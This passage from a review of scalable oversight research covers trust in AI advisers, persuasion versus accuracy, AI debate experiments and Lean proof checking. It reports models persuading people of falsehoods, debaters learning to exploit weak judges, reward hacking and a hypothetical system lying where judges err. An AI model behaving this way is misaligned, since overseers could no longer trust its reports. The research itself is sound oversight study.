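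That strategy can score higher than either partner alone, even if no one catches a mistake through questioning. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. A person knows 30 of the answers and would guess the rest, scoring about 65 alone. The model gets 70 right, including 21 of the 30 that the person knows. If the person answers those 30 and defers to the model on the other 70, the pair gets 30 + 49 = 79 right.

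Now suppose a better model gets 95 right, including all 30 that the person knows. The pair also gets 95 right, and the model's five errors go uncorrected. The person contributed only knowledge that the model lacked, so this contribution shrinks as models improve. Someone overseeing a highly capable system needs to find errors on questions they couldn't have answered alone.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People may have had longer conversations about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in the other task, where people had too little time to read the story they were asked about. Almost nobody could have known those answers in advance, so the gains there need another explanation.

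### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then tested whether people could check a model's answers if they had more time and access to the internet. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered every question, and the freelancers knew it was usually but not always right. Participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also had a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

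Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so both groups could have matched its accuracy by accepting every answer without doing any research.

On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though confidence rose more when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. One participant who ended up endorsing a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

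Finding no contradiction is strong evidence that an answer is right only if the search would probably have exposed a wrong one. Suppose 75% of a model's answers are right, and 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of the wrong ones and never casts doubt on a right one. Of 100 answers, the search would leave 75 right and 17.5 wrong ones unchallenged, so confidence in an unchallenged answer should rise from 75% to about 81%. A participant who became almost certain would be overestimating how often the search catches errors.

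The lists may have made this worse by directing people to the wrong places. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. These subjects were difficult for lay readers, and better help or more qualified judges might still improve the results. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, for instance, participants who had the source article caught roughly 74% of wrong answers.

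People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but seem to need someone to tell them the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave American students reasoning questions, many of them about physics, and had them discuss five with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. In the fifth, the students were on average 95% sure of the right answer, and the model always argued for a wrong one.

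| First four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, after learning the right answers | Persuaded in the fifth, without learning them |
|---|---|---|
| Model always right | 67% | 38% |
| Model always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answer after each conversation trusted the reliable model far more than the unreliable one. Students who didn't learn the answers couldn't tell whether their model was reliable, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The first column also shows a risk for overseers, because a good record made students much easier to mislead. Two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

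Much of the persuasion came from the arguments themselves. Among students who had a conversation, 42% changed their answer, compared with 17% of other students who saw only a line stating which answer was supposedly correct.

### What makes a model persuasive about politics

It matters whether the methods that make a model more persuasive also make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, each instructed to change the person's mind. They measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved compared with a control group, and used another model to fact-check 466,769 claims from the conversations.

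AI models were most persuasive when instructed to use information and evidence. Those instructions moved people by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 points for instructions simply to be as persuasive as possible. But only 62% of the claims that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made under those instructions were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, while its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

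Another method had a model draft at least 12 replies at each step and sent the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. With openly available models, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The pattern has exceptions. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations made their claims more accurate but no more persuasive.

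Making false claims doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and models that made many claims also made more mistakes. In the most persuasive conditions, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes, which would leave a reader about 25 seconds to read and check each of 22 claims.

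Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on issues such as tax and immigration, which have no correct answer, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake. Their results show how accurate the arguments were, but not whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) matched the openly available model Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 formal debates, and five people rated each anonymised transcript. The model won 51.2% of the debates and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

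Raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether that was the model or a person. Removing the names let raters compare arguments without knowing who had made them. It didn't give them a way to check the evidence, so a high score for evidence means only that it impressed them, whether or not it was true.

### Measuring the gap between true and false claims

Persuasiveness isn't a fault in itself. If an AI system finds a real error in a bridge design, its overseer will want it to make a convincing case. The useful measurement is how much more persuasive the system is when it is right than when it is wrong.

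Suppose a judge hears claims from three advisers and accepts or rejects each one.

| Adviser | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Gap | Judge is right if 50% of claims are true | Judge is right if 90% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 70% | 70% |
| Persuasive about everything | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 60% | 84% |
| Persuasive only when right | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 80% | 88% |

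When half the claims are true, the judge's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap. The second adviser persuades the judge more often than the first but leaves the judge less accurate. The third persuades the judge of as many true claims as the second, and the judge is much more accurate.

The last column shows why overall accuracy can mislead. When both advisers are right 90% of the time, the judge is right more often with the second adviser than with the first, but rejects only 30% of the false claims instead of 70%. The judge could have scored 90% by accepting every claim. If false claims are rare but dangerous, the first adviser is safer.

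*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a similar measure for comparing methods of scalable oversight, which help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives an adviser's answer when the adviser defends the truth, minus the logarithm of that probability when the adviser defends a falsehood. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the result is about 0.29. A result of zero would mean that the adviser gains nothing by telling the truth. If developers train a system by rewarding it for convincing the judge, it has a reason to be truthful only if the truth is more convincing.

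Real advisers can resemble the second one in the table. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a quiz with two options per question. For each question, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader paid for success argued for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. With human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

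Claude was more persuasive in both cases, but its gap was 43 points, compared with 50 for humans. At these rates, if half the arguments are for the right answer, people would choose correctly about 71% of the time with Claude and 75% with a human. Claude's greater persuasiveness would help only if it defended the right answer more than about 75% of the time. This assumes that people's trust stays the same, but they might follow a more reliable adviser more often.

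The size of the gap also depends on what the judge knows. Jones and colleagues combined conversations from the experiments in which a model's past record, if it had one, did not indicate whether it was now arguing for a true or a false answer. The models changed people's minds 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 71% when arguing for a false one. The advantage of arguing for a true answer was about one percentage point among people who had been 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to mislead.

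### Can developers widen the gap?

Instructions to the model can make a difference. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. In the first three of the four experiments, a fact-checking system classed about 91% of the theories as false.

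| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models had permission to lie in every row except the second. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by more than half, while the effect of arguing against one stayed about the same. The drop was partly because GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory in about 15% of those conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it was still less convincing than when it had permission to lie. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the request to promote a theory even with permission to lie, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

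These results are encouraging about what developers can do, but an overseer can't assume that a system has such limits. The effect of an instruction to be accurate also depends on whether the model has accurate information, which is more likely for a famous conspiracy theory than for a new scientific question.

User ratings might not reveal the problem. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, people rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one, and they reported learning more new information. Training a model on those ratings would have rewarded the misleading conversations.

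Checking individual claims would help but wouldn't catch everything. Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o increased belief in the theories by an average of 4.6 points, though only about 6% of the claims it made for them were clearly false. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. A reviewer also has to ask whether the conclusion follows and what a well-informed opponent would add.

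## Does debate between AI systems lead human judges to the truth?

Debate usually helps people judge an AI system's answer, but how much it helps seems to depend on whether the debaters can show evidence the judge can trust. In one experiment, judges who hadn't read a story answered 88% of questions about it correctly after debates in which quotations were checked against the text. In another, judges had only the arguments, and 58% chose the right answer, which isn't clearly better than guessing.

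A single adviser can mislead people with true but selective facts. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, so each has a reason to point out what the other left out.

### A game that a liar should lose

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

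"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge doesn't have to consider every fact about both places, because the debaters pick out the line of argument that decides the matter.

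The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a system's best strategy for winning should be to tell the truth and look for convincing ways to explain it. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test for each kind of question.

They also describe a case where the assumption clearly holds. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all, so Alice has to give a figure for each half of the range. She says 95 for the first half, which is right, and 75 for the second, which should be 73. Bob disputes the second half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. A range of a trillion numbers would need about 40 rounds, so a judge with very limited abilities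 can catch a lie in an enormous calculation.

An early experiment used a program as the judge instead of a person. The program tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. Part of this gain came from making the liar name a false digit at the start, since accuracy was only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer.

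In the original proposal, neither system has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Most later experiments instead assign one debater the wrong answer. They test whether a judge can spot a falsehood. Judges must be able to do this for the proposal to work, but their success doesn't show that training would make the systems honest.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Refuting a lie can take far more work than telling it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the 2018 theory allowed the honest debater an exponential number of steps, which no real system could complete for a large problem. For a problem of size 50, an exponential method might need 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a million billion, while a polynomial one might need 50², or 2,500. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues designed debates that the honest side can always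 win in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a related problem called the obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument. One step is wrong, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, but he has to dispute a particular step, and if he picks one at random, he will probably attack a sound one. The judge then sees Bob's objection fail and sides with Alice.

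In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with arguments whose flaws are hard to find. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into steps. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each step is to be right, but doesn't have to find the flaw. If he gives each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To win, Alice has to show that one of his estimates is too high or too low, which she can't expect to do if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

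The method can make an honest argument look weak. If all 100 steps are sound and Bob still gives each one 99%, the estimate for a true conclusion is again 37%. Alice can object, but a judge will struggle to tell 99% from 100%. The theory therefore assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. A conclusion supported by several separate lines of evidence is more likely to meet this condition than one that rests on a long chain. The human experiments below used simpler debates, so they don't test this reply.

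### One debate from start to finish

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people judge debates about science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. The debaters were AI models with access to the full text. In each of three rounds, the models wrote up to 150 words apiece, without seeing what the other was writing. Software checked their quotations against the story and marked exact matches as verified. Judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations.

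One question was who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is a friend and neighbour who goes on a hike with a boy called Eddie. In answer A, which is correct, they look for radioactive minerals, find nothing and have lunch, while in answer B, Eddie teaches her all about isotopes.

In the first round, Debater A quoted a passage in which the two search all morning and Eddie suggests eating their sandwiches. Debater B quoted Eddie's explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive. A judge who stopped after this round would have had evidence for both answers.

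In the second round, Debater A replied that Eddie gave this explanation at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. Debater B quoted more of the explanation but nothing that placed it on the hike. In the last round, Debater A repeated the order of events, while Debater B argued more vaguely that Teena learns from Eddie throughout the story. The judge chose Debater A with 85% confidence because the lesson seemed to have happened at dinner.

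Verifying a quotation confirms that the words are in the story, but not what they refer to. In another of the debates, two visitors to Earth explain their business. Paul is researching human flesh as food, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. Each debater quoted one of these speeches and attributed it to Paul. The debater with the right answer never quoted the nearby words that show who is speaking, and the judge picked the wrong answer with 55% confidence. When judges were wrong, the most common reason was that the truthful debater had chosen quotations poorly.

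The same experiment included consultancy, in which the judge has a single adviser. One consultant had to argue that a stranger called Haron Gorka was living in a town under a false name, though in the story he was a visitor from another star. The consultant quoted several townspeople who had never heard of him and left out a line in which the visitors mention having travelled between stars for centuries. The judge suspected the truth and asked about it, but the consultant replied with more quotations from the townspeople, and the judge chose the wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted the missing line.

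### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In the first human experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of written debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a text.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with longer debates between people. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judges, who hadn't read the stories, decided when to stop. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped too early, after one round or right after changing their mind. When GPT-4 took the debaters' place, debate was no better than consultancy.

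Khan and colleagues' models were more persuasive. Each wrote 16 versions of an argument, and another model chose the one most likely to convince a judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference. Judges were also right to trust their confidence, since 94% of the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence were correct. Those verdicts covered 65% of the questions.

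Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, this time with AI judges. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. This is encouraging for anyone worried about AI systems becoming more persuasive, but in these debates both sides could quote a text that contained the answer. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

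In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate with AI judges on tasks where the debaters had no information hidden from the judge. Debate did not consistently work better than letting the judge answer alone.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of those views, to judge claims, for example that home-made masks filter less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. Each participant judged several claims, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

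| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by the same amount. Consultancy harmed the people with mainstream views, mainly because a consultant with the wrong answer talked them out of the right one. Only 39.5% of those who started with the right answer kept it when the consultant argued against it. Among the sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues also ran debates about climate change, but only with AI judges.

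Debate looks better when compared with consultancy than it would against an ordinary chatbot. Calculations from the published figures suggest that participants were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. The consultant argued for the truth in about half the sessions. If it had done so in 70% of them, and participants had trusted it just as much, consultancy would have been as accurate as debate. Debate is therefore most valuable when the adviser is often wrong or might be dishonest.

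In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five set-ups on less familiar subjects. These were ten scientific developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of up to 100 words. The judges had no text to check and were told not to look anything up.

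In the main debate condition, 92 people chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only four of the 38 who started with the right answer switched away from it. So the debates moved people towards the truth rather than just making them guess again. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

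But 57.6% accuracy is a poor basis for a decision, since about 42 of every 100 verdicts would be wrong. With 92 people, the true figure could be from about 47% to 67%. The gain also looks large partly because this group happened to start below chance. Debate's final score was nine points higher than consultancy's, a difference that could be luck with groups this small.

One of the debates was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely dropped its research into them. One debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other insisted that no aircraft could reliably fly at such speeds for commercial use, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The judges weren't allowed to look up Concorde, which could have settled the dispute in a minute.

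Accuracy averaged 57.6%, but it varied with what people believed beforehand. People who started with a true belief about the general topic were right 70% of the time after the debate. Those who started with a false belief were right only 44% of the time, so the lying debater won more often than the truthful one with this group. If a system learned in training to recognise topics on which people tend to hold false beliefs, it would win more often by lying about those topics, even if honesty won more often overall.

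### Panels of judges

Irving and colleagues thought people's existing beliefs might distort their verdicts, and suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy. Carro and colleagues tried this by sorting judgments they had already collected into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%, a difference of only two groups.

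The gain from voting is about what we would calculate. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 65% of the time. Reaching 90% would take about 41 such judges. This estimate is optimistic because the judges all read the same debate, and an argument that misleads one will probably mislead others.

Discussion did not make the vote more accurate. In another condition, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it.

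People's confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct verdict here than in Khan and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories. When people were at least 75% confident, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% in that experiment.

### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

If judges respond to presentation as well as evidence, a debater can win without the better case. Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested this with 369 people and 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither was allowed to invent facts.

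The researchers left four of the debates unaltered. In the other 64, they rewrote one side's arguments to use a rhetorical trick: padding, jargon, a logical fallacy, or fixing the judge's attention on an early piece of information. They applied each trick equally often to the true accusation and the false one. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would convince half the judges without a trick would convince about 59% with one. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

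The researchers first tested every rewritten debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the side with the trick and none switched away. Otherwise they rewrote it again. A debater that used jargon without this kind of testing might gain less, but a system trained to win debates would get far more practice than these models did. The experiment also left the opposing side's arguments plain, and if both sides used tricks, the effects might partly cancel out.

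A trick that raises a debater's win rate by 8.6 points, as it did in the detective stories, matters most when the evidence is weak. Truthful debaters won 57.6% of the time in Carro and colleagues' study. If the trick added as much there, a liar who used it against an opponent who didn't would win about 51% of the time. Where truthful debaters win 88% of the time, the same liar would win about 21%.

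Recognising the trick seemed to help, but only about 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, against 46% for those who relied on things like motive. The researchers didn't tell anyone to look for physical evidence, so those who did may simply have been better judges.

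Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder to solve.

### What a critic has to offer

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps. They used AI judges and tasks with checkable answers: programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and a second, the critic, chose whether to agree, so neither model had to defend an answer it would not have given. The baseline was also fairer than usual, because the single adviser argued for its own solution.

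Debate beat that baseline for three of the five pairs of models tested, raising the judges' score for recognising both right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. A critic might claim that a program fails on a particular input, and the judge could work through that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a debate, a developer could check whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge tests the critic's claims.

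Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals had no measurable effect, so a single independent criticism may provide most of the benefit with fewer resources. Human judges who cannot read the story being debated may need more than one criticism. In the debate about Teena, the quotation that settled the question came in the second round.

Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges confirm that the effect of debate varies by model. After debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. A company that replaces human judges with a cheaper model can't assume that a procedure that helps people will also help the model.

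### Training systems to win debates

The 2018 proposal was about training, and the evidence on training is newer and more limited. Carro and colleagues' review of the field reports two results from 2026. Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared training through debate with ordinary training on ratings from an AI model. They provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. L. Wells and colleagues trained debaters using a weaker AI model as the judge. The debaters' answers to mathematical problems became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

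The second result makes the detective-story experiment more worrying. Liu and colleagues had to tell their models to use tricks, but Wells and colleagues' debaters found weaknesses in their judge through training alone, and people have weaknesses too. Neither result shows what would happen if a capable model trained for a long time against human judges, which would be expensive to test.

### Why the experiments disagree

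Across the four main human experiments, judges' final accuracy was highest where debaters could show them reliable evidence and lowest where debaters had only arguments. The experiments also used different questions, debaters and judges, so no single factor can explain their results.

| Study | Evidence the debaters could show | Before debate or with no help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
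| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | None | 41% | 49% | 58% |

Prior beliefs probably explain part of the pattern. A judge who knows nothing about a story only has to weigh the quotations, while one who believes supersonic airliners never existed has to give up that belief first. In the first two studies, the debaters also knew far more than the judges, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic must know something the judge doesn't.

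Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, since a judge who is far behind may not be able to follow the argument. This explanation is tentative because they didn't vary the capability gap directly. If it is correct, it would seriously limit debate's usefulness for its intended purpose, overseeing systems much more capable than people.

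The hidden-story experiments may be a good model for some real work. For example, a lawyer checking an AI summary of 10,000 documents could have two AI systems argue over the summary and quote the documents, while software verifies every quotation. The experiments are a poor model for questions like whether a new drug will prove safe, because no existing text contains the answer.

### Debating without knowing who wrote what

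The judge of a debate has to decide which answer is right and doesn't need to know whether a person or an AI wrote the arguments. The debaters were mostly people in Michael and colleagues' study and AI models in Khan and colleagues', but the judges did the same job in both. A quotation that matches the source is equally good evidence whoever found it. An editor could examine a manuscript of unknown origin by having two AI systems debate whether its main conclusion follows from its data.

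Debate requires two debaters who are trying to defeat each other, and judges can't confirm this from the text alone. Two copies of one model may also miss the same important objection. A model from another company, or a human specialist, might catch it.

The procedure also depends on who the judge is. As with other paid ratings, some online judges may copy a chatbot's verdict, and the chatbot may respond to the debate quite differently than the person would. Developers who need a person's judgment may have to watch the judges work in person.

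## Which other procedures work without knowing the author?

Having a computer check a formal proof is the most reliable procedure that works without knowing the author. It applies only to work that someone can state in a formal language, and a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the author meant. AI critics can examine almost any text, but there is little evidence on how many errors they help people catch. Institutions can also change what they require, for example by questioning students in person. Universities and patent offices have already made some of these changes, but the most ambitious proposal has only been simulated.

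### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Everyone knew that AI had written all 722 manuscripts, but knowing this did not help identify the three faulty ones.

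According to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. The three withdrawn papers had none. A program called the kernel checks that every step in a Lean proof follows from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. It applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and nobody has to read the steps.

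People do have to read the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena Project gives a Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any attempted proof. A statement that claims too little is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof.

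Code often proves less than the paper claims. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a similar problem on a small website with 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

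Reading a theorem's statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to a Xena Project post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof if it states the theorem correctly, but those who want to reuse the written argument can't assume it has been checked. Bastounis and his colleagues also proved that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though this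 doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

Software can follow the written argument more closely. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that translate a paper into Lean one result at a time, keeping to the paper's own steps. They mark each result as proved, proved only under named assumptions, faulty or unfinished. Wang tested them on the original versions of three published statistics papers that their authors later corrected. The agents found the known error in all three, at the step named in the correction. This is a small sample, but it is a direct test of whether the procedure finds real mistakes.

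The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, someone published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture (a famous open problem about number sequences) that exploited a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that an older version of a separate checking program also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel soon after receiving the bug report. Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them can recheck Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds, so rechecking most proofs takes very little time.

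Writing a formal proof also takes people far less work than it used to. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. For many papers, the main work left for people is reading the statement and its definitions.

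### AI critics

Most texts have no formal version. For these, an overseer can ask an AI system to list the faults and can then check each one. The system may miss real faults, which makes its critique incomplete, or invent faults, which makes it inaccurate. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) treats completeness and accuracy as separate measures of a critique's quality.

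People often miss errors without help. In an experiment mentioned earlier, only one of 79 human reviews caught an error planted in a paper, so even a mediocre critic could be useful. In a controlled study for *ExCritique* (2026), people found more faulty AI explanations with a tool designed for critique than with a simpler one. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) tested a system that uses simulated participants to find weaknesses in planned experiments. Raters scored its critiques higher than human ones (p = 0.013, so luck alone would rarely produce so large a difference). But the raters were four of the paper's authors, so an independent test would be more convincing.

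A critique can also make reviewers' opinions more alike. In a very small trial for *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of one conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped everyone judge the paper more accurately, or it may have anchored them to one view. One paper isn't enough to tell which, but an editor who wants independent opinions should collect them before showing anyone the critique.

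Invented faults matter most when few texts have real ones. Suppose 20 of 100 papers contain a serious error. A critic reports the error in 70% of those papers and invents one in 15% of the sound papers. It therefore flags 26 papers, 14 correctly and 12 wrongly, and misses six flawed ones. An editor who rejected every flagged paper and accepted the rest would reject 12 sound papers and accept six flawed ones. An editor who checked all 26 flagged papers correctly would accept the 12 sound ones, but would still accept the six flawed papers that the critic missed.

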